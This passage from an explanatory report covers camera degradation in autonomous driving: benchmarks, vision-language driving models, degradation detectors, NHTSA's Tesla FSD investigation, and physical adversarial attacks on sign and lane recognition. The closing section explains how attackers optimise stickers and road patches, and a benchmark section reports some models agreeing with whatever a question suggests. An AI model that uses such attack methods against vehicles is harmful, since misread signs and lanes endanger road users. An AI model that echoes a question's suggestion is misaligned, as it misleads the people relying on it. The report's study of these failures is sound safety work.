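The two studies can both be right. In a simulator, researchers can make the fog as thick as they like and keep the sign far away, whereas real foggy photographs contain whatever traffic happened to be there. Simulation also gives a cleaner comparison. But a simulated image only approximates a real one, and Vassilev and colleagues used real video mainly to check that their results showed the same trend.

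They also measured how much the five detectors disagreed. For each image, they set any score below 0.20 to zero, then calculated the mean and standard deviation. For example, scores of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.10 become 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. The large standard deviation shows that the choice of detector matters for this image. The car is in the safe region if the mean reaches a chosen threshold while the sign is still further away than the stopping distance.

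Disagreement among the five detectors is a useful signal, but they can also agree and be wrong. If the fog is so thick that all five miss the sign, every score is zero, and so is the spread between scores. Because the detectors were all trained on the same photographs, they may also make the same mistakes.

Adding artificial damage to real video is a compromise between using a simulator and photographing real bad weather. For DRIVE-C, Aher recorded driving in Michigan on two days in April 2026 and selected ten clips of about 4.3 seconds each. He applied 12 types of damage, including fog, glare, defocus and sensor noise, to each clip at five strengths, which made 600 degraded clips. Each frame lines up exactly with its clean original, so any change in a network's output must come from the damage.

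DRIVE-C has no labelled boxes around objects, so it can't yet be used to measure how much precision a detector loses. Aher instead tested a network that estimates the "health" of an image on a scale from 0 to 1. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the assigned values, and clean clips received an average of just 0.38. The estimates tracked underexposure well (0.77) and motion blur nearly as well (0.73), but hardly changed with defocus (0.12) or JPEG compression (0.09). The assigned values come from a formula based on the type and strength of the damage, not its effect on driving, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't establish that a car could drive safely.

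Adding fog or rain to a finished picture also leaves out much of what real weather does. Drivers switch on their headlamps, wet asphalt reflects the light, and traffic slows and spreads out. An overlay includes none of these effects unless someone models them separately. However, it keeps the scene and labels the same, which ordinary recordings in real weather do not.

### Driving models that use language

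Some newer driving systems build on vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. These systems can describe the road, answer questions about it or write out the coordinates of a path. Developers hope the broad knowledge these models gain in training will help in situations that are rare in driving data.

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested driving models on 250 nuScenes scenes with simulated darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur. The models predicted where the car should go over the next three seconds. The paper measured how far each path was from the human driver's and how often the car would have hit something. UniAD and VAD do not use language, and the others use a vision-language model.

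| System | Collisions, clean | Collisions, dark | Collisions, fog | Collisions, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13% | 0.35% | 0.56% | 0.69% |
| VAD | 0.22% | 0.45% | 0.30% | 0.89% |
| DriveVLM | 0.29% | 0.50% | 0.44% | 0.49% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58% | 0.55% | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.18% | 0.31% | 0.29% | 0.21% |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 0.14% | 0.25% | 0.17% | 0.17% |

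Liao and colleagues conclude that the language-based systems are more robust to sensor damage. UniAD's collision rate rose the most in fog and snow relative to its rate on clean images. But VAD had fewer collisions in fog than the language-based DriveVLM or OpenEMMA, so the ranking depends on whether one compares the relative increase in collisions or the collision rate itself. RoboDriveVLM is the researchers' own system, and its full version also had radar data that they left undamaged.

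OpenEMMA's collision rate barely changed in any condition, possibly because the model hardly uses the image rather than because it is robust. It also receives the car's speed and curvature over the previous five seconds, which on a straight road are enough to predict the next three seconds fairly well.

The same doubt applies to tests based on questions. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about driving scenes. When Yan and colleagues ran the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on it, accuracy on perception questions was 42.8% with clean images, 41.5% in simulated fog and 36.2% in simulated darkness. Accuracy on questions about the car's behaviour was 60.5% with both clean images and simulated darkness. A model can often guess such answers from the wording, so DriveBench includes a text-only setting, and a score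 that stays the same in that setting does not measure vision.

Models can answer driving questions from learned language patterns, without visual evidence. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, 2026), some models gave confident driving advice with no image at all, while others refused inconsistently. Some answers stayed the same when the test changed the weather in a picture, and some models agreed with whatever the question suggested. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) describes a model that reported a construction zone where there was none. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often this happens on the road.

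ObsDriveBench tests the problem more systematically, using recordings made in real bad weather. Yan and colleagues asked the models how well a given sensor showed an object, which action was appropriate, where the danger was and whether a planned path was safe. The models received the lidar and radar data as pictures of the scene from above.

| Model | Judging what a sensor shows | Choosing a cautious action | Locating the risk | Judging a path |
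|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 92.2% | 53.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5% | 99.8% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.2% | 99.8% | 60.1% | 79.2% |
| DriveLMM-o1 | 35.0% | 93.7% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| ReCogDrive | 35.3% | 96.3% | 52.5% | 66.1% |

Most models chose the cautious action almost every time, but they often couldn't identify what was visible or where the danger was. Yan and colleagues interpret this as models recognising that they should be careful without understanding what is risky. A simpler possible explanation is that the models recommend slowing down whatever the image shows, which would score close to 100% if the cautious answer is nearly always correct in bad weather. Such models would also slow down unnecessarily on a clear road. The reported scores don't show which explanation is right.

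The results by weather also fit poorly with Yan and colleagues' conclusion that most models judge visibility best in normal weather. Two of the off-the-shelf models have the same weather scores as each other to two decimal places, probably because of a copying error. Of the nine others with scores by weather, seven did best in rain, sleet, snow or fog. GPT-5 scored 39.6% in normal weather and 53.6% in sleet. The models seem to judge visibility poorly in any weather, perhaps partly because the lidar and radar pictures are unfamiliar to them.

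The labels may also be biased because language models drafted them. InternVL3-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B wrote the first versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro refined them, and all three were then tested on them. Gemini had the best overall result of the off-the-shelf models, which may partly reflect agreement with its own earlier judgments. Human reviewers approved over 97% of the questions in each category, but a reviewer who starts from a plausible answer is more likely to accept it. The other two models scored below 40% on judging what a sensor shows, so helping to write the labels did not guarantee a high score.

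### From image scores to driving

All these tests score single images or short recordings, and the model's output has no effect on the next image. In a moving car, a steering error changes the camera's position and therefore every later image. If a network's heading is 2° too far left for five seconds at 20 km/h, the car drifts sideways at about 0.19 metres per second and ends up almost a metre off course. If the error instead alternates between 2° left and 2° right in successive frames, the average squared error is the same, but the car shakes slightly and stays near its path.

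Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested how image damage affects a small network that steers a Volkswagen Passat directly from camera images. They trained the network on 150 drives along one 450-metre public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that stick out into the lane. They first applied 41 types of image damage to a recording of 3,840 frames and measured how far the steering output changed. They then applied the damage to the live camera images while the car drove part of the street at 20 km/h. They started at the strongest of five damage levels and reduced the level after each failure.

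| Image change | Average squared steering error on the recording | Strongest level at which the car finished | What happened above that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 1 | Erratic steering at the start |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 2 | Too little steering in a turn |
| Frost | 1.11 | 1 | Too much steering, then collisions |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 5 | No failure |
| Equalised brightness | 0.65 | 5 | No failure |
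| Darkening | 0.56 | 4 | Too little steering in a turn |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 2 | Too much steering |
| Blur as through rough glass | 0.23 | 2 | Too much steering |
| Snow | 0.21 | 5 | No failure |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 4 | Collision |
| Motion blur | 0.07 | 5 | No failure |

The test on the recording correctly identified snowflakes, glare and frost as dangerous. But although raindrops changed the steering more than twice as much as JPEG compression did, the car finished its route with the strongest raindrops and went off course with moderate compression. The health network in DRIVE-C also barely responded to compression, so neither test would have identified compression as a serious problem for this car. Equalised brightness made the steering jerkier than any other change in the table, enough for a passenger to notice, but the run still counts as a success.

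An average over many frames can also hide a sudden mistake. One change to the white balance never raised the average squared error above 0.03, but in the worst case it moved the steering command by 1.07 radians, about a sixth of a turn of the wheel. Averaged over 3,840 frames, a single error of that size adds only 0.0003 (1.07²/3,840). Whether such an error matters depends on where the car is and how quickly the next frames correct it.

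Across all the image changes that the car could run, the rank correlation between error on the recording and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that none of the five worst cases on the recording were among the five worst on the road. This is weaker evidence than the moderate correlation and the individual mismatches, because the paper lists one outcome for each type and level of change. A failure rate can therefore apparently only be 0 or 1, and more than thirty cases tie for worst.

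The mismatch was larger in the car's second driving system, which used lidar. Randomly removing lidar points cut detections on the recording by about 26%, but the car still finished at the strongest level. Scattered noise cut detections by less than 4%, yet the car failed at all three levels. Even in runs that succeeded under other kinds of damage, nearby vehicles sometimes disappeared from the detections for a few frames. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that these short gaps disrupt the planner. Losing a parked car just as the planner chooses a path matters more than missing many objects behind the vehicle.

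The study has no driving results for the camera system in simulated fog or falling rain, two of the most relevant conditions, because both simulations were too slow to run on the moving car. The camera delivers a frame about every 33 milliseconds, but the fog simulation took 288 milliseconds per frame and the rain simulation could take up to 138. The lidar system drove with simplified, faster simulations of both and failed at all three levels of each. On the recording, the simplified rain had removed only about 9% of the detections.

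The camera network also drove the full street in real conditions, three times in each. It finished all three runs in normal conditions but only one on a wet road. It finished none with mud on the windscreen, with real raindrops or in low sun. Two of the three runs in low sun ended in a collision within the first 14% of the route. A version retrained on artificially damaged images completed every run.

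The car coped with the strongest artificial raindrops but did worse with real ones, which is the clearest sign that simulation can understate a hazard. Part of the difference may come from the longer route, but real drops also bend light and move across the glass. The network is much smaller than those in production cars and had learned only one street, so its failure rates don't apply to them. However, a production system also has to steer from wherever its earlier mistakes have put the car, and a test on recorded images leaves that out whatever the size of the network.

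## Detecting that the cameras cannot see

A car with a badly degraded image can still avoid a crash if its software detects the problem early enough for the car to slow down or the driver to take over. The software needs separate measurements to detect degradation, because the main network's confidence scores sometimes stay high on a ruined image. It usually needs several, because fog, glare and dirt change an image in different ways.

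### Signs of a degraded image

The simplest methods measure the picture itself. To estimate blur, software can compare each pixel with its neighbours:

second difference = left neighbour − 2 × pixel + right neighbour

To measure sharpness, the software adds the values of each pixel's two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel's own value. A row of pixels across a sharp edge might have the values 60, 60, 180, 180, which gives 120 and −120 for the two middle pixels. If dirt spreads the same edge out to 60, 60, 90, 120, 150, 180, 180, the largest results are only 30 and −30. The software squares the results and averages them over the image, so the blurred edge adds one-sixteenth as much to the average as the sharp one. A low average suggests blur, but a clean camera facing a snowfield also produces one, and rain streaks can raise the average of a poor image by adding sharp edges. Overall contrast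 is no more reliable, since daytime fog produced the images with the highest contrast in the Ingolstadt hall tests.

A better test for fog uses distance. Fog removes contrast at a steady rate per metre, so software can estimate that rate from two stretches of the same lane line:

β = ln(C₁ / C₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the differences in brightness between paint and asphalt at distances d₁ and d₂. If the difference is 50 levels at 10 m and 20 levels at 40 m, β is about 0.031 per metre and the meteorological optical range is about 98 m. An even film on the glass changes both differences by the same proportion, so this test responds to fog but not to dirt. It also assumes that the paint is equally worn at both distances. If the far stretch is more faded, the software will report fog on a clear day.

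Dirt is easier to detect over time because the scene moves across the image as the car drives, while a patch of mud stays on the same pixels. Software can flag pixels that barely change for several seconds. This doesn't work in a parked car, and the software can mistake clear sky for dirt because sky hardly changes either. Newer systems therefore use trained networks, like those of Beránek and colleagues, to map the blocked areas, so the car can react only to dirt that hides the road.

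Another approach is to check whether sensors or networks disagree. If the radar detects a vehicle 60 m ahead and the camera doesn't, at least one of them is wrong, though it may be the radar. Comparing two cameras mounted side by side can reveal a smear that covers only one of them, but fog and low sun degrade both. Comparing several neural networks has a similar limit, because they can all miss the same object.

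Finally, software can test whether an image resembles the training data. One method trains a second network to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. It learns to do this only for the kinds of image in its training set, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests unfamiliar input. Another method checks the main network's internal values. If one of these averaged 10 on the training images with a standard deviation of 2, and it is now 18, the new image is four standard deviations from normal. But unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. A carnival float in clear daylight could trigger an alarm, while thick fog that hides a pedestrian may register as normal if the training set included many foggy images.

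### An empty road and a hidden obstacle

The planner's list of objects is empty when the road is clear, and also when fog has pushed a stopped lorry's score below the threshold. The two situations carry very different risks:

chance of a hidden vehicle = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance that a vehicle is standing in the lane ahead, and r is the detector's recall for such vehicles. The formula gives the chance that a vehicle is there when the detector reports nothing. If p is 1 in 1,000 and recall is 99% in clear air, this chance is about 1 in 100,000. If fog cuts recall to 20%, it rises to about 1 in 1,250. The planner receives the same empty list in both cases, but the risk in fog is 80 times higher.

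One remedy is to require positive evidence that the road is clear. If a network detects asphalt only out to 50 m, the planner can treat everything beyond as unknown and choose a speed that lets the car stop within that distance, as careful drivers do in fog. However, the network may label a washed-out patch of the image as asphalt, because the road nearly always continued in its training images.

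### Missed alarms and false alarms

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature drives a car slowly through a car park while the owner watches on a phone. Twice in snowy car parks, the software didn't detect that snow had blocked the cameras, and the car hit a parked vehicle. NHTSA found that neither user stopped the car, although the blocked view was visible in the app. In January 2025, Tesla released updates so that the software would miss fewer blockages caused by snow or condensation.

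A more sensitive detector would catch more of these cases, but it would also raise more false alarms, which can easily outnumber the real ones. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor for 1% of driving time, or 100 minutes in every 10,000. A detector that catches 95% of those minutes gives 95 correct alarms. If it also reacts to only 2% of the other 9,900 minutes, it gives 198 false ones. About two-thirds of the alarms are then false, and drivers soon learn to ignore them.

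A less intrusive alert annoys drivers less, but an inattentive driver is more likely to miss it. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In a 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of whether drivers still respond to the alert.

False alarms are more serious if the car brakes in response. The best evidence comes from complaints about phantom braking in Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years, a group of 695,000 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports about 25,900 incidents. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, often on fast roads in sunshine with shadows on the surface. They were reacting falsely to the road, not to a degraded camera, but the effect on following traffic is the same. NHTSA identified no collisions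 and closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

This suggests that a car could slow down moderately whenever visibility is in doubt without causing many crashes. Driving a kilometre unnecessarily at 64 km/h instead of 100 km/h adds about 20 seconds. The evidence is weaker for fog, where drivers behind a braking car see it much less clearly than in sunshine.

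Reports of phantom braking fell from 45 in 2024 to three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem. Such an update can work by making the car less likely to react, which risks more missed hazards. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla whether changes that reduced phantom braking in poor visibility also made the software miss more real obstacles.

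### How much time is left

At 100 km/h, a car travels 27.8 metres per second. With 100 m of visibility, it covers the visible distance in 3.6 seconds. If a stationary lorry appears at the edge of that distance, the car has to detect it, react and brake within 100 m.

The table uses the stopping-distance formula from Vassilev and colleagues, with a friction coefficient of 0.75 for dry asphalt and an assumed 0.2 for packed snow. The delay is the time from when the lorry appears to when braking starts.

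| Delay before braking | Distance to stop from 100 km/h, dry | Distance to stop from 100 km/h, snow | Highest speed for stopping within 100 m, dry | Highest speed for stopping within 100 m, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 81 m | 228 m | 113 km/h | 64 km/h |
| 3 s | 137 m | 283 m | 80 km/h | 53 km/h |
| 6 s | 220 m | 367 m | 52 km/h | 40 km/h |

On the dry road, braking takes 53 m, so the car has 1.7 seconds before it must start braking. On snow, the car would hit the lorry at about 71 km/h even if it braked at once, so only a lower speed beforehand would prevent the crash.

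Drivers often need longer than 1.7 seconds to take over. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading.

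These times don't transfer directly to a Level 2 car, whose driver is supposed to be watching already and may brake before any alert. People also respond faster in an emergency than they did in that simulator. But the participants received a clear request to take over, and a driver who gets no warning may not realise that anything is wrong.

The usable distance is also shorter than 100 m if that figure is a meteorological optical range, because a vehicle 100 m away would retain only 5% of its contrast. A network that needs 20% wouldn't detect the vehicle until it was 54 m away, and the car needs nearly all of that distance to brake on a dry road.

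To give a useful warning, the software therefore has to detect the fog itself, before any obstacle appears in it. It can do this by measuring how much a lane line fades on an empty road. Suppose the software takes one second to recognise the fog and half a second to issue an alert, and the driver takes three seconds to respond. The car travels 125 m in those 4.5 seconds. That is acceptable if the road is clear for that distance, but not if the software recognises the fog only when the lorry is 100 m away.

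### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and released a software update at that time to detect when the cameras' view is degraded. NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 into how FSD performs in poor visibility.

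NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that Tesla reported under a standing federal order. In each, a car using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car in the fatal crash as a 2021 Model Y and the other three as Model 3s. NHTSA's investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

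NHTSA was concerned about drivers as well as the software. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), its first letter to Tesla in the case, it wrote that drivers might not know they were responsible for deciding whether conditions suited the system. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear for itself. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because the car has wipers and headlamps.

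On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new stage, covers nine crashes, including the fatal one, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It also lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

The upgrade also narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024, NHTSA was asking whether FSD responded properly to poor visibility. By 2026, it was asking whether FSD detected that its own view had degraded and warned the driver appropriately. Cameras inevitably lose contrast in fog, but their maker can reasonably be expected to provide a timely warning.

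In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, again without a timely warning to the driver. In all of these additional crashes, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the planner received no record of a vehicle that was there.

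The nine crashes do not show how often FSD fails in fog or whether it is worse than an unaided driver, who also has trouble with fog and low sun. Calculating a crash rate would require knowing the distance driven with FSD in such conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but those figures won't separate miles driven in fog from miles driven in clear weather.

The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office added in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the company's records may be missing the worst crashes.

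### Tesla's side of the case

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after filing the report on it. The company analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed. Even in those three, an earlier warning might still have left the driver too little time. Tesla offered no such estimate for the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it.

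According to the memo that closed the first stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network uses the image sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. If so, the network could recover detail that processing throws away, but not detail lost to saturation or stray light, or blocked by fog or dust.

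NHTSA has not established how well this capability works. In its July 2026 letter, it asks for a technical description, test results, a list of the cars and software versions that have the capability, and Tesla's view on whether it would have helped in each crash. NHTSA also asks how far away the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It could use these distances to check whether the car can stop within its range of sight.

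Some of NHTSA's questions concern Tesla's degradation detector, which has an older version called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and another called "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust their training data contained, how often each version was right or wrong, and what threshold triggers an alarm. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility once it comes into view, to alert the driver, and to disengage after the alert.

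NHTSA has also asked for the emails, tests and safety assessments behind "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla submitted during the first stage. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't establish that Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented the crashes.

Tesla formally says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, but its public messages have been less cautious. NHTSA collected examples, including Tesla's statement that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions". When a post described trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk replied that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which NHTSA also included. Both statements could encourage a driver to leave FSD on in weather that it handles badly. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether these claims match the system's design and its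 performance in tests.

The case remains unresolved. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes, photon counting, the radar document and the driver alerts. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the case as an engineering analysis, and no recall had followed.

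Chakraborty (2026) reports that NHTSA must complete the engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. NHTSA can also close the analysis without seeking one. Electrek's headline *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* is right about the procedure but makes a recall sound more certain than it is.

### Handing over, slowing and stopping

A Level 2 car can hand over to its driver when the camera fails, but switching off immediately removes steering assistance while the driver is still working out what has happened. A safer design keeps steering as well as it can, slows gradually and sounds an alarm until the driver responds. NHTSA has asked Tesla how its cars control the brakes and steering at or before disengagement.

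A handover also depends on the driver's attention, which is harder to check in some of the conditions that defeat the forward cameras. Tesla monitors the driver's face and eyes with a cabin camera. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes. Many people wear sunglasses to drive into a low sun, so the monitoring can fail just as glare reaches the forward camera.

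One driver reported that FSD failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved only at the last moment. Digital Trends lists this among several cases that each need to be judged on their own evidence. If his account is accurate, the driver acted as the fallback, as Level 2 requires, but with almost no time to spare.

A passenger in a car without a steering wheel or pedals cannot take over, however early the car warns that its cameras cannot see. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that the vehicle has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The document opens an audit of how Tesla certified the vehicle and provides no evidence about the Cybercab's performance in fog.

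Such a car has to provide its own fallback, and its first option is to slow down. With 100 m of visibility on snow and a one-second delay, it could continue at 64 km/h. If visibility keeps falling, it has to slow down further, and on a fast road it eventually becomes a danger to the traffic behind it. It then needs to leave the road or stop. An operator can also withdraw the whole service before bad weather arrives.

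A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 14 seconds and 193 m to stop if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. If its cameras fail completely as it begins to brake, it has to follow the road for that distance using its last good image, a stored map and sensors that measure its own movement. A heading error of one degree would put it 3.4 m to one side by the end, almost the full width of a lane. Braking at 5 metres per second squared shortens the distance to 77 m on a dry road, but packed snow doesn't provide enough grip for that.

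Stopping in the lane also leaves the car in the path of drivers who may not see it in the fog. The shoulder is usually safer, but to reach it the car must find the edge of the road and check that nobody is standing there. It must do this while its cameras can still detect the shoulder, so a driverless system needs to start its fallback earlier than a supervised one.

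## How deliberate attacks differ from weather and wear

Slowing down when the image loses contrast protects a car in fog, but may do nothing against a deliberate attack. An altered stop sign can appear in a sharp, well-exposed picture that passes every test for blur, glare and dirt. The attacker looks for a pattern that the network misreads, and leaves the image quality unchanged.

### How an attacker finds the worst case

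An attacker can run the training calculation in reverse, holding the network's weights fixed and changing the image to increase the error. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the usual form of the search:

find the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ < ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and L is the network's error. δ is the attacker's change to the image, and ε limits its size.

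A toy example shows why the search is so effective. Suppose a network multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by one brightness level, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically changes by about 1 (0.01 × √10,000). If an attacker instead moves each pixel in the direction that raises the total, nothing cancels and the total changes by 100. The two altered images look equally noisy to a person. Real networks are more complicated, but fog and dirt, like the random noise, rarely match a network's weaknesses, so they usually have to change the image a great deal to do the same damage.

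An attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate the best change directly. Without them, the attacker has to design the pattern on a substitute network and hope it also works on the real one. A pattern on a road or sign must also survive printing and work from many distances and angles, so the attacker searches for one that succeeds across a range of views.

### From stop signs to road surfaces

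The best-known attack is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made the stickers look like street art and chose them so that a network would read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. It did so in photographs from all 15 camera positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) from the sign and up to 60° to one side. The researchers then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it from about 250 feet (76 m) at up to 20 mph. The network misread 84.8% of the sampled frames, but none of the frames of an unaltered sign.

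Eykholt and colleagues had built this network and knew its weights, and it could choose among only 17 types of sign. They also cropped each picture around the sign by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the network read the sign as a speed limit about 70% of the time, though it still misread about 90% of the pictures overall.

A car must first use a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) responded to the sticker study within months and reported the finding in its title. Eykholt and colleagues then reported an improved attack that worked on one detector, YOLO.

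Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes lane-marking attacks on a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. The team first put patches around a lane line, which removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest set that worked seemed so conspicuous that a driver would notice. The team then stuck a few small stickers on the road at a junction. The car treated them as a continuation of its lane and steered into the oncoming lane.

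The researchers suspected that the line was hard to erase because Tesla had trained its network on many broken and partly hidden lines. If so, the training that helps a car follow worn paint may also make it more likely to mistake a few stray marks for a lane. The account omits the number of attempts in the junction test, so it shows that the error was possible but not how likely it was. Tesla, in a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its summary, dismissed the test as "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time.

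Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, designed patches that look like dirty road repairs to make a car leave its lane before its driver could react. They tested the patches on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by inserting them digitally into recordings of 80 real driving scenes and recalculating the later frames as the car went off course. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the reaction time they assumed for an average driver. Patches 24 to 36 m long succeeded in at least 97.5% of the scenes, after about 0.9 seconds on average, while patches 12 m long succeeded in 66%.

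The patches had to be long because the car can turn its wheels only slightly between one frame and the next. Sato and colleagues calculated that a single misread frame moves a car sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph (72 km/h). An attack on lane keeping therefore has to work over many consecutive frames, much as a salt film affects every image until someone cleans the glass.

Sato and colleagues tested the stages of the attack separately rather than driving a car over a real patch, which they could not legally lay on a public road. In a printed model at one-twelfth scale, the software output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° they had calculated. The effect persisted at 12 light levels up to 1,210 lux, about as bright as an overcast midday but much dimmer than sunshine. They then drove a Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h and fed the false lane positions into its software,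 bypassing the camera. With automatic emergency braking on throughout, the car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The Camry runs are good evidence of what happens once a lane estimate is badly wrong, whatever the cause, but they don't test whether a real patch would produce that estimate.

### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system and describes the effect as consistent in real driving. However, success on one car proved a poor predictor of success on others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published methods for hiding signs, including one by Eykholt and colleagues, on four production models from 2023 and 2024.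 They designed a version of each attack on each of two substitute networks. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, car and sign.

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one research network to another. Both successes involved stop signs and the same model of car, which missed the sign every time with the right stickers. The other three models never missed it, so the overall rate doesn't describe any of the four cars.

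Wang and colleagues tested at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Success meant only that the car failed to display the sign. They rebuilt the three attacks because the original code was not public. They estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. But that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

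They attribute part of the gap to memory. In a separate test, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign needs to succeed only once. If the chance of success is p at each of n independent moments, then

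chance of hiding a real sign throughout = pⁿ

chance of a fake sign registering at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a car remembers any sign it detects, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each of ten moments keeps it hidden throughout in only 35% of cases. A fake sign with a 10% chance of being detected at each moment is detected at least once in 65% of cases. Under a measure that accounts for this memory, some earlier attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded less than 7% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

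However, memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on it, and the only car that any attack defeated had memory. Differences in the cameras, networks and training data probably matter too.

The same memory changes how ordinary hazards affect a car. A car that detects a stop sign between two bursts of spray can still display it. If glare makes the software report a sign that isn't there, the car may store that sign too.

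### Salt laid on purpose and by accident

Salt on a road can be an unintended hazard or a deliberate attack, depending on why somebody put it there. In *Autonomous Trap 001* (2017), the artist James Bridle drew a double ring of salt around a car on Mount Parnassus in Greece. The outer line was broken and the inner one solid, like road markings that allow a car to cross in one direction only. A self-driving car that obeyed them could drive into the ring but not out.

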